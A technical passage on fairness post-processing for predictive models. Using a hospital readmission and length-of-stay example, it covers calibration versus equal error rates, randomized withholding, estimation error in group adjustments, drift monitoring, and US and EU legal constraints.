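Randomizing decisions does not change the underlying probabilities. A hospital that shows these probabilities to doctors may want them to have equal errors across groups too, and to stay calibrated, but in general it can't have both.

For a probability, the counterpart of the miss rate is the average shortfall among cases, meaning how far their predictions fall below 1. The counterpart of the false positive rate is the average excess among non-cases, meaning how far their predictions are above 0. Take 100 patients with a calibrated probability of 0.8. The 80 who return each have a shortfall of 0.2, which adds up to 16. The 20 who don't return each have an excess of 0.8, which also adds up to 16. The two totals match at every probability, so they match for the whole group. If a fraction $r_a$ of group $a$ returns,

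$$r_a \times \text{average shortfall} = (1 - r_a) \times \text{average excess}$$

The average shortfall equals the average excess in a group where half the patients return, and is four times the excess in a group where a fifth return. The two groups can have the same shortfall and the same excess only if both are zero, which requires perfect predictions. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) uses this relation in a short geometric proof of a theorem by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan.

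Two approaches partly avoid this conflict. One is to accept approximate equality. Jiang and Dobriban kept the groups' flagged shares, both error rates and the meaning of a flag all roughly equal, on records of criminal defendants and on census income data. The other is to change the outcome rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* considers people who choose their outcome, such as whether to comply with a regulation. An institution can first equalize error rates by randomizing, and then set different rewards or penalties for each group until both comply equally often. This removes the conflict, but the same decision may then have different consequences in different groups. It also doesn't help the hospital much, because patients mostly don't choose whether to return.

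### Withholding information

Calibration does allow the hospital to equalize one kind of error. Pleiss and colleagues define a cost as any weighted sum of the shortfall and the excess, with weights that aren't negative. The group with the higher cost keeps its predictions. In the other group, each person's prediction is replaced, with probability $\alpha$, by the group's average rate. The people who get the average are a random sample of the group, so the average is correct for them and the predictions stay calibrated. The group's cost moves in a straight line from its original value to the cost of giving everyone the average, and the two groups' costs match when

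$$\alpha = \frac{c_{\text{higher}} - c_{\text{lower}}}{c_{\text{average}} - c_{\text{lower}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{higher}}$ and $c_{\text{lower}}$ are the two groups' original costs, and $c_{\text{average}}$ is the cost the lower-cost group would have if everyone in it got the average prediction.

The hospital's readmission probabilities have an average shortfall among cases of 0.55 in group 1 and 0.40 in group 0. A third of group 0 is readmitted, so giving all of its patients a probability of 0.33 would produce a shortfall of 0.67. The formula gives $\alpha$ = 0.155/0.268, or 0.58. To equalize the shortfalls, the hospital would therefore have to replace its predictions for 58% of group 0 with 0.33. This would raise the average excess among group 0's non-cases from 0.20 to 0.28. Group 1's would stay at 0.22, so the gap in average excess would grow.

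Withholding predictions also raises the overall log loss more than shifting log-odds does. To close the gap in log loss among cases, the hospital would have to withhold 79% of group 0's predictions, which would add 0.048 to the overall log loss. The shift in the last section closed the same gap and added 0.006, but the shifted predictions were no longer calibrated.

But for the costs they define, Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method does better if nobody can improve the original predictions. They also prove that if the groups' outcome rates differ, calibrated predictions can't also equalize a second, different cost unless they are perfect.

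Their experiments had mixed results:

- On census income data, they equalized the shortfall between men and women, but the gap in the excess widened.
- On heart-disease records, middle-aged and older adults had almost the same cost to begin with (a missed condition counted three times as much as a false alarm), so the method changed little.
- For COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, no solution existed. Matching the excess for Black defendants would have required predictions for white defendants that were worse than giving everyone the average.

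The method fails on COMPAS because the formula works only if $\alpha$ is at most 1, and $\alpha$ is larger than that here. The paper concludes that the most useful change would be to improve predictions for Black defendants with more data or better features.

The same method works for predictions in days. If the predictions equal the true conditional means, replacing one with the group's average adds the squared distance between them to its expected squared error. Averaged over group 1, that distance is the variance of the group's predictions, so the hospital should withhold a fraction

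$$\alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}_0 - \text{MSE}_1}{\text{Var}(f \mid A = 1)}$$

In the length-of-stay example, the gap is 5 and the predictions have a variance of 16, so 5/16 of group 1's patients, or about 31%, get a prediction of 4 days. Their average stay is 4 days, so bed totals stay right on average, and recentring won't undo the adjustment as it would undo a constant shift. But about 6 in every 100 patients in group 1 are emergencies who get a prediction of 4 days instead of 12.

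If the gap were 20, no fraction would work, because giving everyone in group 1 the average raises its MSE by only 16. For an imperfect model whose predictions are right on average, the denominator should be the variance of group 1's actual stays minus its current MSE, which is how much the group's MSE would rise if everyone got the average.

### The objection to lotteries

Two patients in group 1 can have identical charts and flags, yet only one gets a call because the other lost a random draw. Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) list three objections to randomizing in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. It discards information the hospital already has. It harms people by chance, not necessarily those who are hardest to predict. And when only the better-served group's decisions change, that group loses and the other gains nothing. Pleiss and colleagues raise similar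 objections to their own method, and doubt that people would accept it in health care or criminal justice.

The last objection, about levelling down, applies equally to a constant shift in days, but the others are specific to lotteries. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) illustrate them in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, using Hardt and colleagues' credit data. Under the equalized-odds rule, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 had the same 50% chance of a loan, although those with 25 were 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance of a loan, despite having nearly the same risk of default as one with 25.

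They fix this by letting the chance of a loan rise smoothly with the score between the two thresholds. The applicant with a score of 49.5 then had 2.6 to 5.25 times the chance of the one with 25, depending on the curve. The error rates stayed almost equal, and accuracy changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. Because this removes the sudden jumps with so little effect on either, there is little reason to use a flat lottery when a score is available. Two people with the same score can still get different decisions, though.

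Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend lotteries themselves. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that when several people have a claim to something that can't be divided, a chance of getting it is the next best thing to getting it. People with stronger claims should have a better chance, but those with slightly weaker claims should still have some chance. Jain and colleagues add that predicted claims are uncertain. In one census dataset, 95% of people have the same recorded features as others who had the opposite outcome. If many employers buy the same hiring model, a fixed rule may also reject the same people everywhere, while a lottery spreads the rejections among more people.

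This is a good argument for a lottery among patients of similar risk when the nurses can't phone them all, but it doesn't justify most of the randomization in this section. The 73.3% rule takes calls away from patients because of another group's error rate, even if the nurses have time to phone them, and it gives every flagged patient in group 1 the same chance, however strong their claim. The argument supports withholding even less, because giving an accurate prediction to a patient in group 1 doesn't take one from anybody else.

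Another response is to remove the randomness afterwards. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) gives each person the most probable decision under a randomized rule, which may reduce accuracy somewhat or leave a small gap. This works well when the rule gives almost everyone one decision with probability near 1, as that paper's method does. Applied to the 73.3% rule, it would restore every original decision and the whole gap. A fixed assignment that imitates a lottery would preserve the rates, but *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) warns that such schemes can give similar people very different decisions.

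Tang and Zhang also warn that people could misuse a randomized predictor so that its output is no longer random. For example, a nurse who can rerun the draw may do so until a patient gets a flag. The hospital should therefore draw once per patient and record the result.

Instead of randomizing, Noriega-Campero and colleagues would collect more information about the people who are harder to predict. They tested this on four datasets, including a survey of 70,305 Mexican households in which the task was to identify the poor. By varying how many features they collected for each group, they equalized both error rates. When they held the total amount of information fixed and required calibration and equal opportunity, both groups had much lower error rates than under randomization. A hospital that can order more tests for patients whose diagnosis is unclear should try this before randomizing.

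### When adjusting afterwards is not optimal

Randomizing a model's outputs can also work worse than using a different model. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) construct an example where correcting the best possible classifier for equalized odds makes it useless. Half the people have a positive outcome. Group membership matches the outcome for, say, 95% of people, and a single feature matches it for 90% and is independent of group given the outcome.

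The most accurate rule flags everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, and is wrong 5% of the time. Everyone in a group gets the same decision, so the output doesn't distinguish cases from non-cases within a group. The only way to equalize the error rates by adjusting this output is to give everyone the same chance of being flagged, and the resulting decisions are wrong half the time. But a rule that used only the feature would satisfy equalized odds and be wrong 10% of the time.

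The failure comes from reducing the model's output to a yes or a no. In this example, the true probabilities are 0.99 and 0.68 in group 1, depending on the feature, and 0.32 and 0.01 in group 0. Thresholds of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 would recover the feature-only rule exactly, without randomization. Hardt and colleagues prove that an optimal equalized-odds rule can always use just the true probability and the group. A hospital buying a model should therefore ask for the probabilities as well as the yes-or-no outputs.

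Using probabilities doesn't help if the model is too simple. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues allow the model to use only one of two inputs, group membership or a feature. Training selects group membership because it is more predictive, so the model's scores contain no information about the feature. Correcting those scores to satisfy equalized odds gives a constant prediction with a squared error of 0.25. A model trained on the feature alone would satisfy equalized odds with an error of 0.09.

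Real scores fall between these extremes. Hardt and colleagues bound the loss from using an imperfect score. Suppose that, for each combination of group and outcome, the share of people scoring above every threshold is within $d$ of the share whose true probabilities are above it. Then the corrected rule's expected loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2\sqrt{2}\,d$ above the best possible. This guarantee is loose, since a $d$ of 0.05 allows about 14 extra percentage points of error. The extra loss seems to be much smaller in practice, at least on tabular data. Cruz and Hardt (2023) found no sign of Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples among the 11,000 models they trained on such data for *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*.

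Tang and Zhang prove that, for a model that outputs only decisions, training under the constraint with all the features available is never worse than correcting the decisions afterwards. Woodworth and colleagues propose doing both. They train a model with approximately equal error rates on half of the data, then use the other half to correct the remaining differences by randomizing the model's outputs. If a vendor's model gives probabilities, the hospital can combine them with its own patient records in a new model and apply group thresholds to the new model's output.

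## Estimating the adjustment from data and what estimation error does to it

The shifts and thresholds so far came from true means, variances and probabilities. A hospital has to estimate these from past patients, and any mistakes in the estimates carry over to the adjustment. If one group is small, the adjusted model can have a larger error gap than the original.

### The procedure

The hospital needs separate sets of patients for training the model, computing the adjustment and testing the result. It can't test on the adjustment set, because a constant shift makes the gap in that set exactly zero, even if the shift works badly on new patients. All admissions of the same patient belong in the same set. The test set should contain the most recent admissions, which are probably the most similar to future ones. A hospital with a vendor's model can skip the training set and divide its records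 between the other two.

For predictions in days, the steps after training are:

1. Recentre each group's predictions on the adjustment set.
2. Compute both groups' MSEs there, and the gap with its standard error.
3. Stop if the gap is smaller than the hospital is willing to act on.
4. Otherwise, add the square root of the gap to every prediction in the group with the smaller MSE.
5. Recompute the gap on the test set and report it with a bootstrap interval.

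The published formula, which computes a different shift for each value of the features, requires more estimates in step 4. The hospital estimates the group shares by counting patients and the propensities by fitting a model that predicts group from features. To estimate the conditional variances, it squares the residuals of held-out patients and, separately in each group, fits a model that predicts these squares from the features. It then inserts all the estimates into the formula. Nabi and colleagues give a procedure like this that works with any suitable learning method. The procedure first checks whether the measured gap is below a threshold and, if it isn't, uses the estimated variances to decide which group to shift. They don't say how to choose the threshold.

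There is no formula for the $\lambda$ that equalizes log loss among cases, so the hospital has to search for it. It tries values between $-q_1$ and $q_0$, shifts the log-odds accordingly, and keeps the value that brings the gap on the adjustment set closest to zero. Nabi and colleagues tried 100,000 evenly spaced values in their simulations. Since the gap crosses zero only once, the hospital can instead repeatedly halve the range, which takes about 20 steps.

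### Why training residuals are too small

A model fits some of the noise in its training records, so its residuals on them are smaller than the noise. For a correct linear model with $k$ coefficients, fitted by least squares to $n$ records with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the squared errors average $\sigma^2(1 - k/n)$ on the training records and $\sigma^2(1 + k/n)$ on new patients with the same features.

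Suppose the hospital fits a separate model with 30 coefficients to each group, using 100 records from group 0 and 1,000 from group 1. The true variances are 9 for group 0 and 4 for group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True variance | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Average squared residual, training patients | 6.3 | 3.88 | 2.42 |
| Average squared error, new patients | 11.7 | 4.12 | 7.58 |

A shift based on the training residuals would add 2.42 to group 1's MSE and leave a gap of more than 5. With 60 coefficients instead of 30, the squared training residuals would average 3.6 in group 0 and 3.76 in group 1. The hospital would then conclude that group 1 has noisier outcomes and worsen group 0's predictions, which are already much less accurate.

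Held-out residuals don't have this problem, but their squares include model error as well as noise. This is an advantage for equalizing errors. If the hospital uses the squared residuals in place of the true variances, the published formula can also close a gap that comes only from model error, as long as the shifted group's predictions are right on average for each kind of patient.

### How a mistake in the gap carries through

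Let $G$ be the true gap and $\hat G$ the estimate. The constant shift adds $\hat G$ to the better-served group's MSE, so the gap that remains is

$$G - \hat G$$

If the true gap is 5 and the hospital estimates 6.2, group 1's MSE rises from 4 to 10.2, which is 1.2 above group 0's. With 200 patients in group 0 and 1,000 in group 1, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.92, so the remaining gap will usually be between −1.8 and 1.8. Recentring is also imprecise, because group 1's mean residual has a standard error of 0.06 days. This brings the standard error of the remaining gap to about 0.96.

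The formula also holds when $\hat G$ has the wrong sign. If the true gap is 0.5 and the hospital estimates −0.5, it shifts group 0's predictions, which raises that group's MSE by 0.5 and doubles the gap to 1. The table shows how often such mistakes happen if the standard error stays at 0.92 and the hospital always adjusts.

| True gap | Chance of worsening the wrong group | Chance that the gap grows |
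|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 59% |
| 1 | 14% | 28% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 3% |
| 5 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The gap also grows when the hospital picks the right group but overestimates the gap by more than a factor of two, which is why each value in the last column is twice the one before it. The gap that remains after adjustment is entirely estimation error, so its size averages 0.73 in every row. A hospital with a true gap of 0.5 would have a smaller gap, on average, if it didn't adjust its model.

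This suggests a value for the threshold that Nabi and colleagues leave open. If the hospital adjusts only when the estimated gap is above 1.8, about twice its standard error, it would worsen the wrong group less than 1% of the time when the true gap is 0.5. But it would leave a true gap of 2 in place about 41% of the time. More patients from group 0 would make both mistakes less likely.

The quality of the original model doesn't appear in $G - \hat G$. A similar result holds for demographic parity. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* bounds how far the adjusted predictions violate the constraint, and the bound holds for any starting model and depends on the size of the adjustment sample. A poor starting model instead makes the adjusted predictions less accurate. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) likewise separates error in the fitted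 scores from error due to a finite adjustment sample. However, the adjustment sample for demographic parity doesn't need outcomes. Equalizing errors does require them, so the hospital has to wait until it knows how long each patient stayed.

Thresholds have the same problem. Suppose the hospital picks thresholds that flag exactly 60% of cases in each group, using 200 cases in group 1 and 100 in group 0. On new patients, the true positive rates will differ from 60%, with standard errors of about 3.5 percentage points in group 1 and 4.9 in group 0, so the gap between them has a standard error of about 6 points. The hospital could therefore report equal rates on its adjustment set and still have a gap of 10 points on new patients.

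For demographic parity, Zeng and colleagues prove that having to estimate group thresholds can raise the error of even the best possible method. The problem was small on the much larger census income data. When they aimed to flag equal shares of men and women, the shares differed by 0.8 percentage points on average. With limits on the difference set between 2 and 14 points, the actual differences were 0.4 to 0.7 points below the limit.

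### Why the published formula is less stable

Unlike the constant shift, the published formula divides by the propensity $\pi_1(x)$, so when the propensity is small, a small error in estimating it can change the shift a lot.

| True $\pi_1(x)$ | Estimated $\pi_1(x)$ | Correct shift | Estimated shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 4.1 days | 4.2 days |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 32 days | 46 days |

The same error of one percentage point hardly matters in the first row but adds two weeks in the second. If the hospital estimates $\pi_1(x)$ by counting and has 100 patients with these features, there is a 13% chance that none of them belongs to group 1. In that case the estimated propensity is zero, and the formula is undefined because it divides by zero. A fitted model avoids this only by extrapolating from patients with other features.

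Where few members of a group share the features, other estimates are unreliable along with the propensity. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026), which adjusts predictions using estimated means and group probabilities, points out that errors in the two are coupled because both come from limited training data. In the hospital, having few such patients also makes the variance estimates unreliable.

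Taking the square root adds a bias. Suppose one kind of patient is equally common in both groups and has a variance of 4 in each, so the correct shift is zero. If the hospital estimates each variance from 50 patients, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 1.1. Half the time the difference is negative and has no real square root, so a programmer might set it to zero. Doing this adds 0.45 to group 1's MSE for these patients on average. The additions are never negative, so they don't cancel between different kinds of patients.

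Grouping similar patients would make the estimates less noisy but also less specific. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) analyses this trade-off for a different fairness criterion, one that must hold at every value of a variable. Dividing that variable into narrower intervals makes the comparisons more exact but leaves fewer people in each interval, and the risk that an interval contains nobody from one of the groups is highest when the smallest group is small. The constant shift for equal MSE avoids this trade-off because equal MSE compares only whole groups.

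### What the simulations tested

Nabi and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,600 people. They measured the true loss and gap of every adjusted predictor on a separate set of one million people.

The adjusted predictors came close to satisfying the average-effect constraint, which requires that predictions not change on average when only the group changes. The predictors' overall MSE approached the best possible value as the datasets grew. With up to 100 features, the constraint still held approximately at every sample size, but the MSE approached that value more slowly.

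The results were less reliable for equal log loss among cases. The adjustment nearly eliminated the original gap of 0.12 in large samples, but in some small samples it produced a predictor with a larger gap than before, probably because a gap of 0.12 is hard to measure with so little data. The formulas that generated the data imply only about 20 cases per group in a dataset of 100 people, and an average log loss over 20 cases typically varies by about 0.1 from sample to sample.

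The theory in the supplement bounds the error of the adjusted probabilities by the error of the original ones alone. This can't be right in general, because a badly estimated $\lambda$ produces the wrong adjustment even when the original probabilities are perfect.

Nabi and colleagues also tried models that wrongly left out interactions and curved relationships. The constraints still held, but the overall MSE was no longer the best possible. They ran this test only for the average-effect constraint and a related one on direct effects. Both constraints concern the predictions, so an analyst can check them without knowing any outcomes, and a poor outcome model has little effect on whether they hold. An error gap depends on the outcomes, so the published equal-MSE formula may be less robust to a poor outcome model. The paper has no simulation or large-sample analysis of that formula.

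### A wrong denominator

One printed formula in the method for log loss among cases needs correcting before use. It is meant to estimate $q_a$, the fraction of all patients who belong to group $a$ and return. The formula correctly adds up the predicted probabilities in the group, but it divides by the number of patients in the group instead of the number in the whole sample, so it gives the return rate within the group.

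The sample in the readmission example has 1,000 patients. Group 1 has 700 of them, including 200 cases, so the printed formula gives 200/700 = 0.29 instead of 200/1,000 = 0.20. For group 0, it gives 0.33 instead of 0.10.

This affects the search for $\lambda$ because the printed search uses $1/q_a$ to turn each group's total loss into an average. With the wrong denominator, it looks for the point where

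$$p_1 \times \text{loss}_1 = p_0 \times \text{loss}_0$$

where each loss is the average log loss among the group's cases. This makes the losses equal only if the groups are the same size. In the hospital, 70% of patients are in group 1, so the search would try to make the loss in group 0 more than twice as large as in group 1. It would settle on $\lambda \approx 0.27$, far outside the valid range, which ends at 0.10. The log loss among cases would be 0.69 in group 1 and 1.62 in group 0. The original gap was 0.29, and the "corrected" one would be about 0.9 in the other direction.

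Comparing the two average losses directly fixes most of the problem. The gap then closes even if $q_a$ is still wrong in the formula for the shift, but the adjustment is not split between the groups in the best proportion, so the overall log loss rises by 0.007 instead of 0.006. Dividing by the full sample size also corrects the split.

The simulations couldn't have revealed the mistake. The formulas that generated the data put about 49% of the simulated people in one group and 51% in the other, so the printed version and the correct one would have given nearly the same results. The code used for the simulations may not contain the error.

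### Which gap to estimate

Nabi and Benkeser examined estimation more closely for causal definitions of fairness, which limit the effect of group membership along certain paths. The analyst can satisfy the constraint even if the outcome model is wrong, as long as they correctly estimate how far that model violates it. Reaching the lowest possible loss under the constraint requires good estimates of everything, including the outcome model.

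They compared four ways of estimating the violation, again with 1,000 simulated datasets at each size. In one test they deliberately left a term out of the outcome model. A plug-in estimate, which averages the model's own predictions, still controlled the constraint in large samples, and so did a variant that reweights those predictions. Inverse weighting, which reweights the observed outcomes, did not, because it estimates the effect of group membership on the real outcomes, which differs from the effect on the faulty model's predictions. The fourth estimator combines these approaches so that it stays accurate even if some of its parts are wrong. Statisticians usually prefer such robustness, but this estimator also targets the effect on real outcomes. Its results were less clear, though they seemed to be drifting away from zero as samples grew.

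Robustness didn't help when there were many features either. In small samples with 100 features, the plug-in estimate and its reweighted variant did better than the combined estimator, which Nabi and Benkeser had expected to do best.

These results don't cover error parity, but the same reasoning applies. The hospital should estimate the gap in its own model's error between the two groups, which it can measure directly from squared errors on held-out data. Estimating the two groups' noise floors, even with a sophisticated method, gives the gap that a perfect model would have instead.

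Nabi and Benkeser also point out that if some kinds of people are rare in one group, the optimal solution to their constraints changes a few predictions a lot and leaves most almost unchanged. They call this a "blessing of positivity violations" because it keeps the overall loss low, but they recommend checking whose predictions change a lot. The published equal-MSE formula also concentrates its changes on a few predictions, but without lowering the overall loss.

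### What survives a change in outcome rates

An adjustment that works on the test set can stop working when the patient population changes. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case where the outcome becomes more or less common in a group, but people with the same outcome and group have the same mix of features as before. For example, long stays might become more common in group 1 while the charts of long-stay patients look the same as before.

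Under this assumption, a fixed rule keeps its true and false positive rates, because each rate is calculated only among people with the same outcome. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal log loss among cases therefore continue to hold, but criteria that combine people with different outcomes do not. The table shows a rule with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%.

| Group 1 | 20% stay long | 40% stay long |
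|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share flagged | 24% | 38% |
| Overall error rate | 12% | 14% |
| Flagged patients who do stay long | 67% | 84% |

Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier can't satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change, unless the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly. Such a change can also make equal overall error rates unequal. For example, if a rule flags 45% of long stays and 5% of short ones, its error rate in a group rises from 15% to 20% when the share of long stays rises from 20% to 30%.

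Their experiments match the theory. On simulated data, the gap in equalized odds stayed at about 3 percentage points however much the outcome rates changed, while the gap in shares flagged grew from nearly zero to more than 20 points. But they designed the changes so that the assumption held, so the experiments can't show how often real changes satisfy it. If a hospital starts discharging patients earlier, the charts of patients who return may look different, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

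The guarantee also holds only if nobody changes the rule. Suppose the readmission rate in group 1 falls from 29% to 20%. The old probabilities are now too high, and the standard correction, which Asiaee and Aryan apply separately in each group, subtracts 0.47 from group 1's log-odds. A probability of 0.45 becomes 0.34. If the hospital leaves group 1's threshold at 0.44, patients with that probability drop off the phone list and the group's true positive rate falls from 60% to 37.5%. Group 0's rate stays at 60%, so the update violates equal opportunity even though it corrects the probabilities. To keep the same list, the hospital has to lower group 1's threshold by the same amount on the log-odds scale, from 0.44 to 0.33.

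### Why a shift in days goes stale

Equal MSE has no such guarantee. The shift of 2.24 days closes an MSE gap of 5 squared days, and that gap depends on how much lengths of stay vary and which patients are in each group.

Suppose the hospital reorganizes emergency care, and the variance of emergency stays falls from 12 to 8 in both groups. Average stays don't change, so the unshifted predictions are still correct on average. Group 0's MSE falls from 9 to 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. Group 1's MSE would be 3.2 without the shift, but the old shift still adds 5, which makes it 8.2. Group 1 now has the higher error only because nobody updated the shift. The shift that equalizes the errors is now √3, or about 1.73 days.

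A change in the mix of patients can do the same damage. If emergencies rise from 20% to 50% of group 1 and the variances keep their original values, group 1's MSE rises from 7 to 12, while group 0's stays at 9. Nabi and colleagues similarly warn that, under their average-effect constraint, a change in the population's features alone can make a previously fair predictor unfair.

Gaps between groups can change over time in real hospitals. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 operations at US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The study covers more than 1.7 million operations. Gaps between Black and White patients and between women and men changed, both in the original models and in versions they recalibrated whenever overall calibration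 got worse.

The updates affected overall performance more than the gaps. When a gap was already changing, updating the model sometimes returned the gap to its earlier level and sometimes widened it. That isn't surprising, since the updates targeted calibration for all patients together. None of these models had a fairness adjustment, so the study doesn't show how quickly such an adjustment becomes outdated. But it is strong evidence that one check before deployment isn't enough.

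### Monitoring the adjustment

The hospital should store each patient's original and shifted predictions, along with the patient's group and the size of the shift. Staff can then use the shifted predictions to check whether the groups' errors are still equal, and the original ones to work out what the shift should be now. Without the original predictions, staff would have to reconstruct them whenever the shift changed.

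Each quarter, staff can recompute the gap in both sets of predictions, with bootstrap intervals. In the emergency-care example, group 1's MSE ends up 2 higher than group 0's. If errors are roughly normal, a check with 200 patients in group 0 and 1,000 in group 1 would detect this about 83% of the time. A smaller hospital should combine several quarters. Even a national system can have too few patients for some comparisons. In Davis and colleagues' first test set, the difference between women and men in the share of deaths the model predicted had an interval from −22.5 to 21.5 percentage points.

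Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Over ten years, forty quarterly checks with 95% intervals would raise about two false alarms even if nothing changed, so it is sensible to confirm an alarm with the next quarter's patients before changing the shift.

The hospital can see on the day of admission whether emergencies make up a growing share of a group's admissions, but it may take up to 30 days after discharge to learn of a readmission. A change in the mix of patients is therefore a good reason to do the next check early. After any update to the model, the hospital should rerun the whole procedure, starting with recentring.

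Acting on the predictions can distort the readmission checks. If a nurse's call prevents a return, the records show a flagged patient who didn't come back, which counts as a false positive. If the calls work better in one group, the groups' measured error rates will diverge even though the model is as accurate as before. Leaving a few flagged patients uncalled at random would separate the effect of the calls from a change in the model's accuracy, but it would also withhold help from people who may need it. Comparing return rates before and after the calls began doesn't deny anyone a call, but it is a weaker check.

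*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists as an unsolved problem whether and when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to pause a tool. Post-processing makes this decision easier in one respect, because the hospital can suspend the adjustment and keep the model. If a check shows that the adjustment is too large, staff can set it to zero the same day and use the original predictions until they have data from enough patients to estimate a new one.

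## When group membership is unknown or may not be used

Every adjustment so far requires knowing a person's group when making the prediction. The hospital adds 2.24 days to a predicted stay because the patient is in group 1, or flags a probability of 0.50 in one group but not in the other. The law forbids using group membership this way in some fields, and in others it is legal but the group records are wrong or missing. The alternatives are to estimate the group or to use one rule for everybody.

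The law often distinguishes between using group data to test a model and using it to make predictions. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes this distinction in US consumer lending, where a lender may not consider race in a live decision but may use demographic data to design and audit the decision process.

### United States

The clearest ban is in hiring. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, now part of Title VII, makes it illegal to adjust employment test scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring model's score probably counts as a test result. If so, the ban rules out constant shifts, group thresholds and group-specific lotteries.

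Employers have more freedom before they give a test than afterward. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in its results, but it allowed employers to consider how to give all candidates a fair opportunity while designing a test.

In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Fallah and colleagues note that people commonly read it as ruling out different models for different groups. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does let a statistically sound scoring system use age, as long as the age of applicants 62 or over isn't counted against them. The regulation also generally bars lenders from asking about race or sex, with exceptions including monitoring data for mortgages and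 certain self-tests. Many lenders therefore have to guess their applicants' groups even to measure an error gap.

A 2024 federal rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act allowed hospitals to use decision tools that take race, sex or age as inputs, but required them to make reasonable efforts to identify such tools and reduce the risk of discrimination.

Executive Order 14281, of April 23, 2025, concerns disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that harms one group more without sufficient justification. This differs from disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group. The order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review pending cases that relied on disparate-impact liability. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for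 disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for recipients of federal money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, so a lender should check which version of the regulation is in force.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Title VII itself provides for disparate-impact claims, so private plaintiffs can still bring them. The order reduced the federal pressure to close a gap between groups, but it left in place the bans on closing it by treating groups differently, including through group-specific outputs.

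### European Union

European data protection law normally restricts the processing of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act makes an exception for high-risk AI systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools. Providers of these systems may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

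These conditions suit a one-time correction better than a group-specific shift, because the hospital must know every new patient's group for as long as it uses the shift. Sex and age are not among the sensitive categories, so using them doesn't require this permission.

Permission to process data does not include permission to treat people differently, because EU equality law still applies to the outputs. In *Test-Achats* (2011), for example, the Court of Justice struck down the exemption that had let insurers use statistics to charge men and women different premiums.

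The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would amend the AI Act to move the permission to a new Article 4a and extend it to organizations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. It would also postpone the high-risk rules, which the 2024 text scheduled for August 2026. A hospital that uses a vendor's model should check the Act's current text, because the 2024 text gives the permission to the vendor.

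### Fitting the adjustment with wrong group labels

Suppose the hospital may use group membership and knows it for every new patient, but the old records it uses to fit the adjustment contain mistakes. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, analyse Hardt and colleagues' equalized-odds method in this situation. They prove that neither the gap in true positive rates nor the gap in false positive rates can grow if two assumptions hold:

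- Among people with the same true group and the same outcome, errors in the recorded group are unrelated to the model's decision.
- For each outcome, the two groups' mislabelling rates add up to at most 100%, and neither rate is 100%.

The vendor's model flags 80% of returning patients in group 1 and 60% in group 0, with a false positive rate of 20% in both. Suppose 200 of the returning patients are in group 1 and 100 are in group 0, and a tenth of each are recorded in the wrong group. The records then list 110 returning patients in group 0, including 20 who belong to group 1, and 190 in group 1, including 10 who belong to group 0.

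Mixing the groups makes them look more alike. The true positive rates appear to be 64% and 79%, a gap of 15 points instead of 20, and the hospital closes only this apparent gap. If group 0 keeps its original decisions, the real rates end up at 60% and 64%.

The proof gives a limit on what remains. For people with outcome $y$, the new gap is at most the old gap multiplied by

$$P(A=1 \mid \text{recorded as } 0, Y=y) + P(A=0 \mid \text{recorded as } 1, Y=y)$$

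Here that is 20/110 + 10/190 = 0.23, so at most 4.7 of the original 20 points can remain. (The theorem as printed swaps the two groups' mislabelling rates, but the last steps of the proof use them correctly.) Most of the 0.23 comes from the smaller group, where the same error rate produces a larger share of wrong labels.

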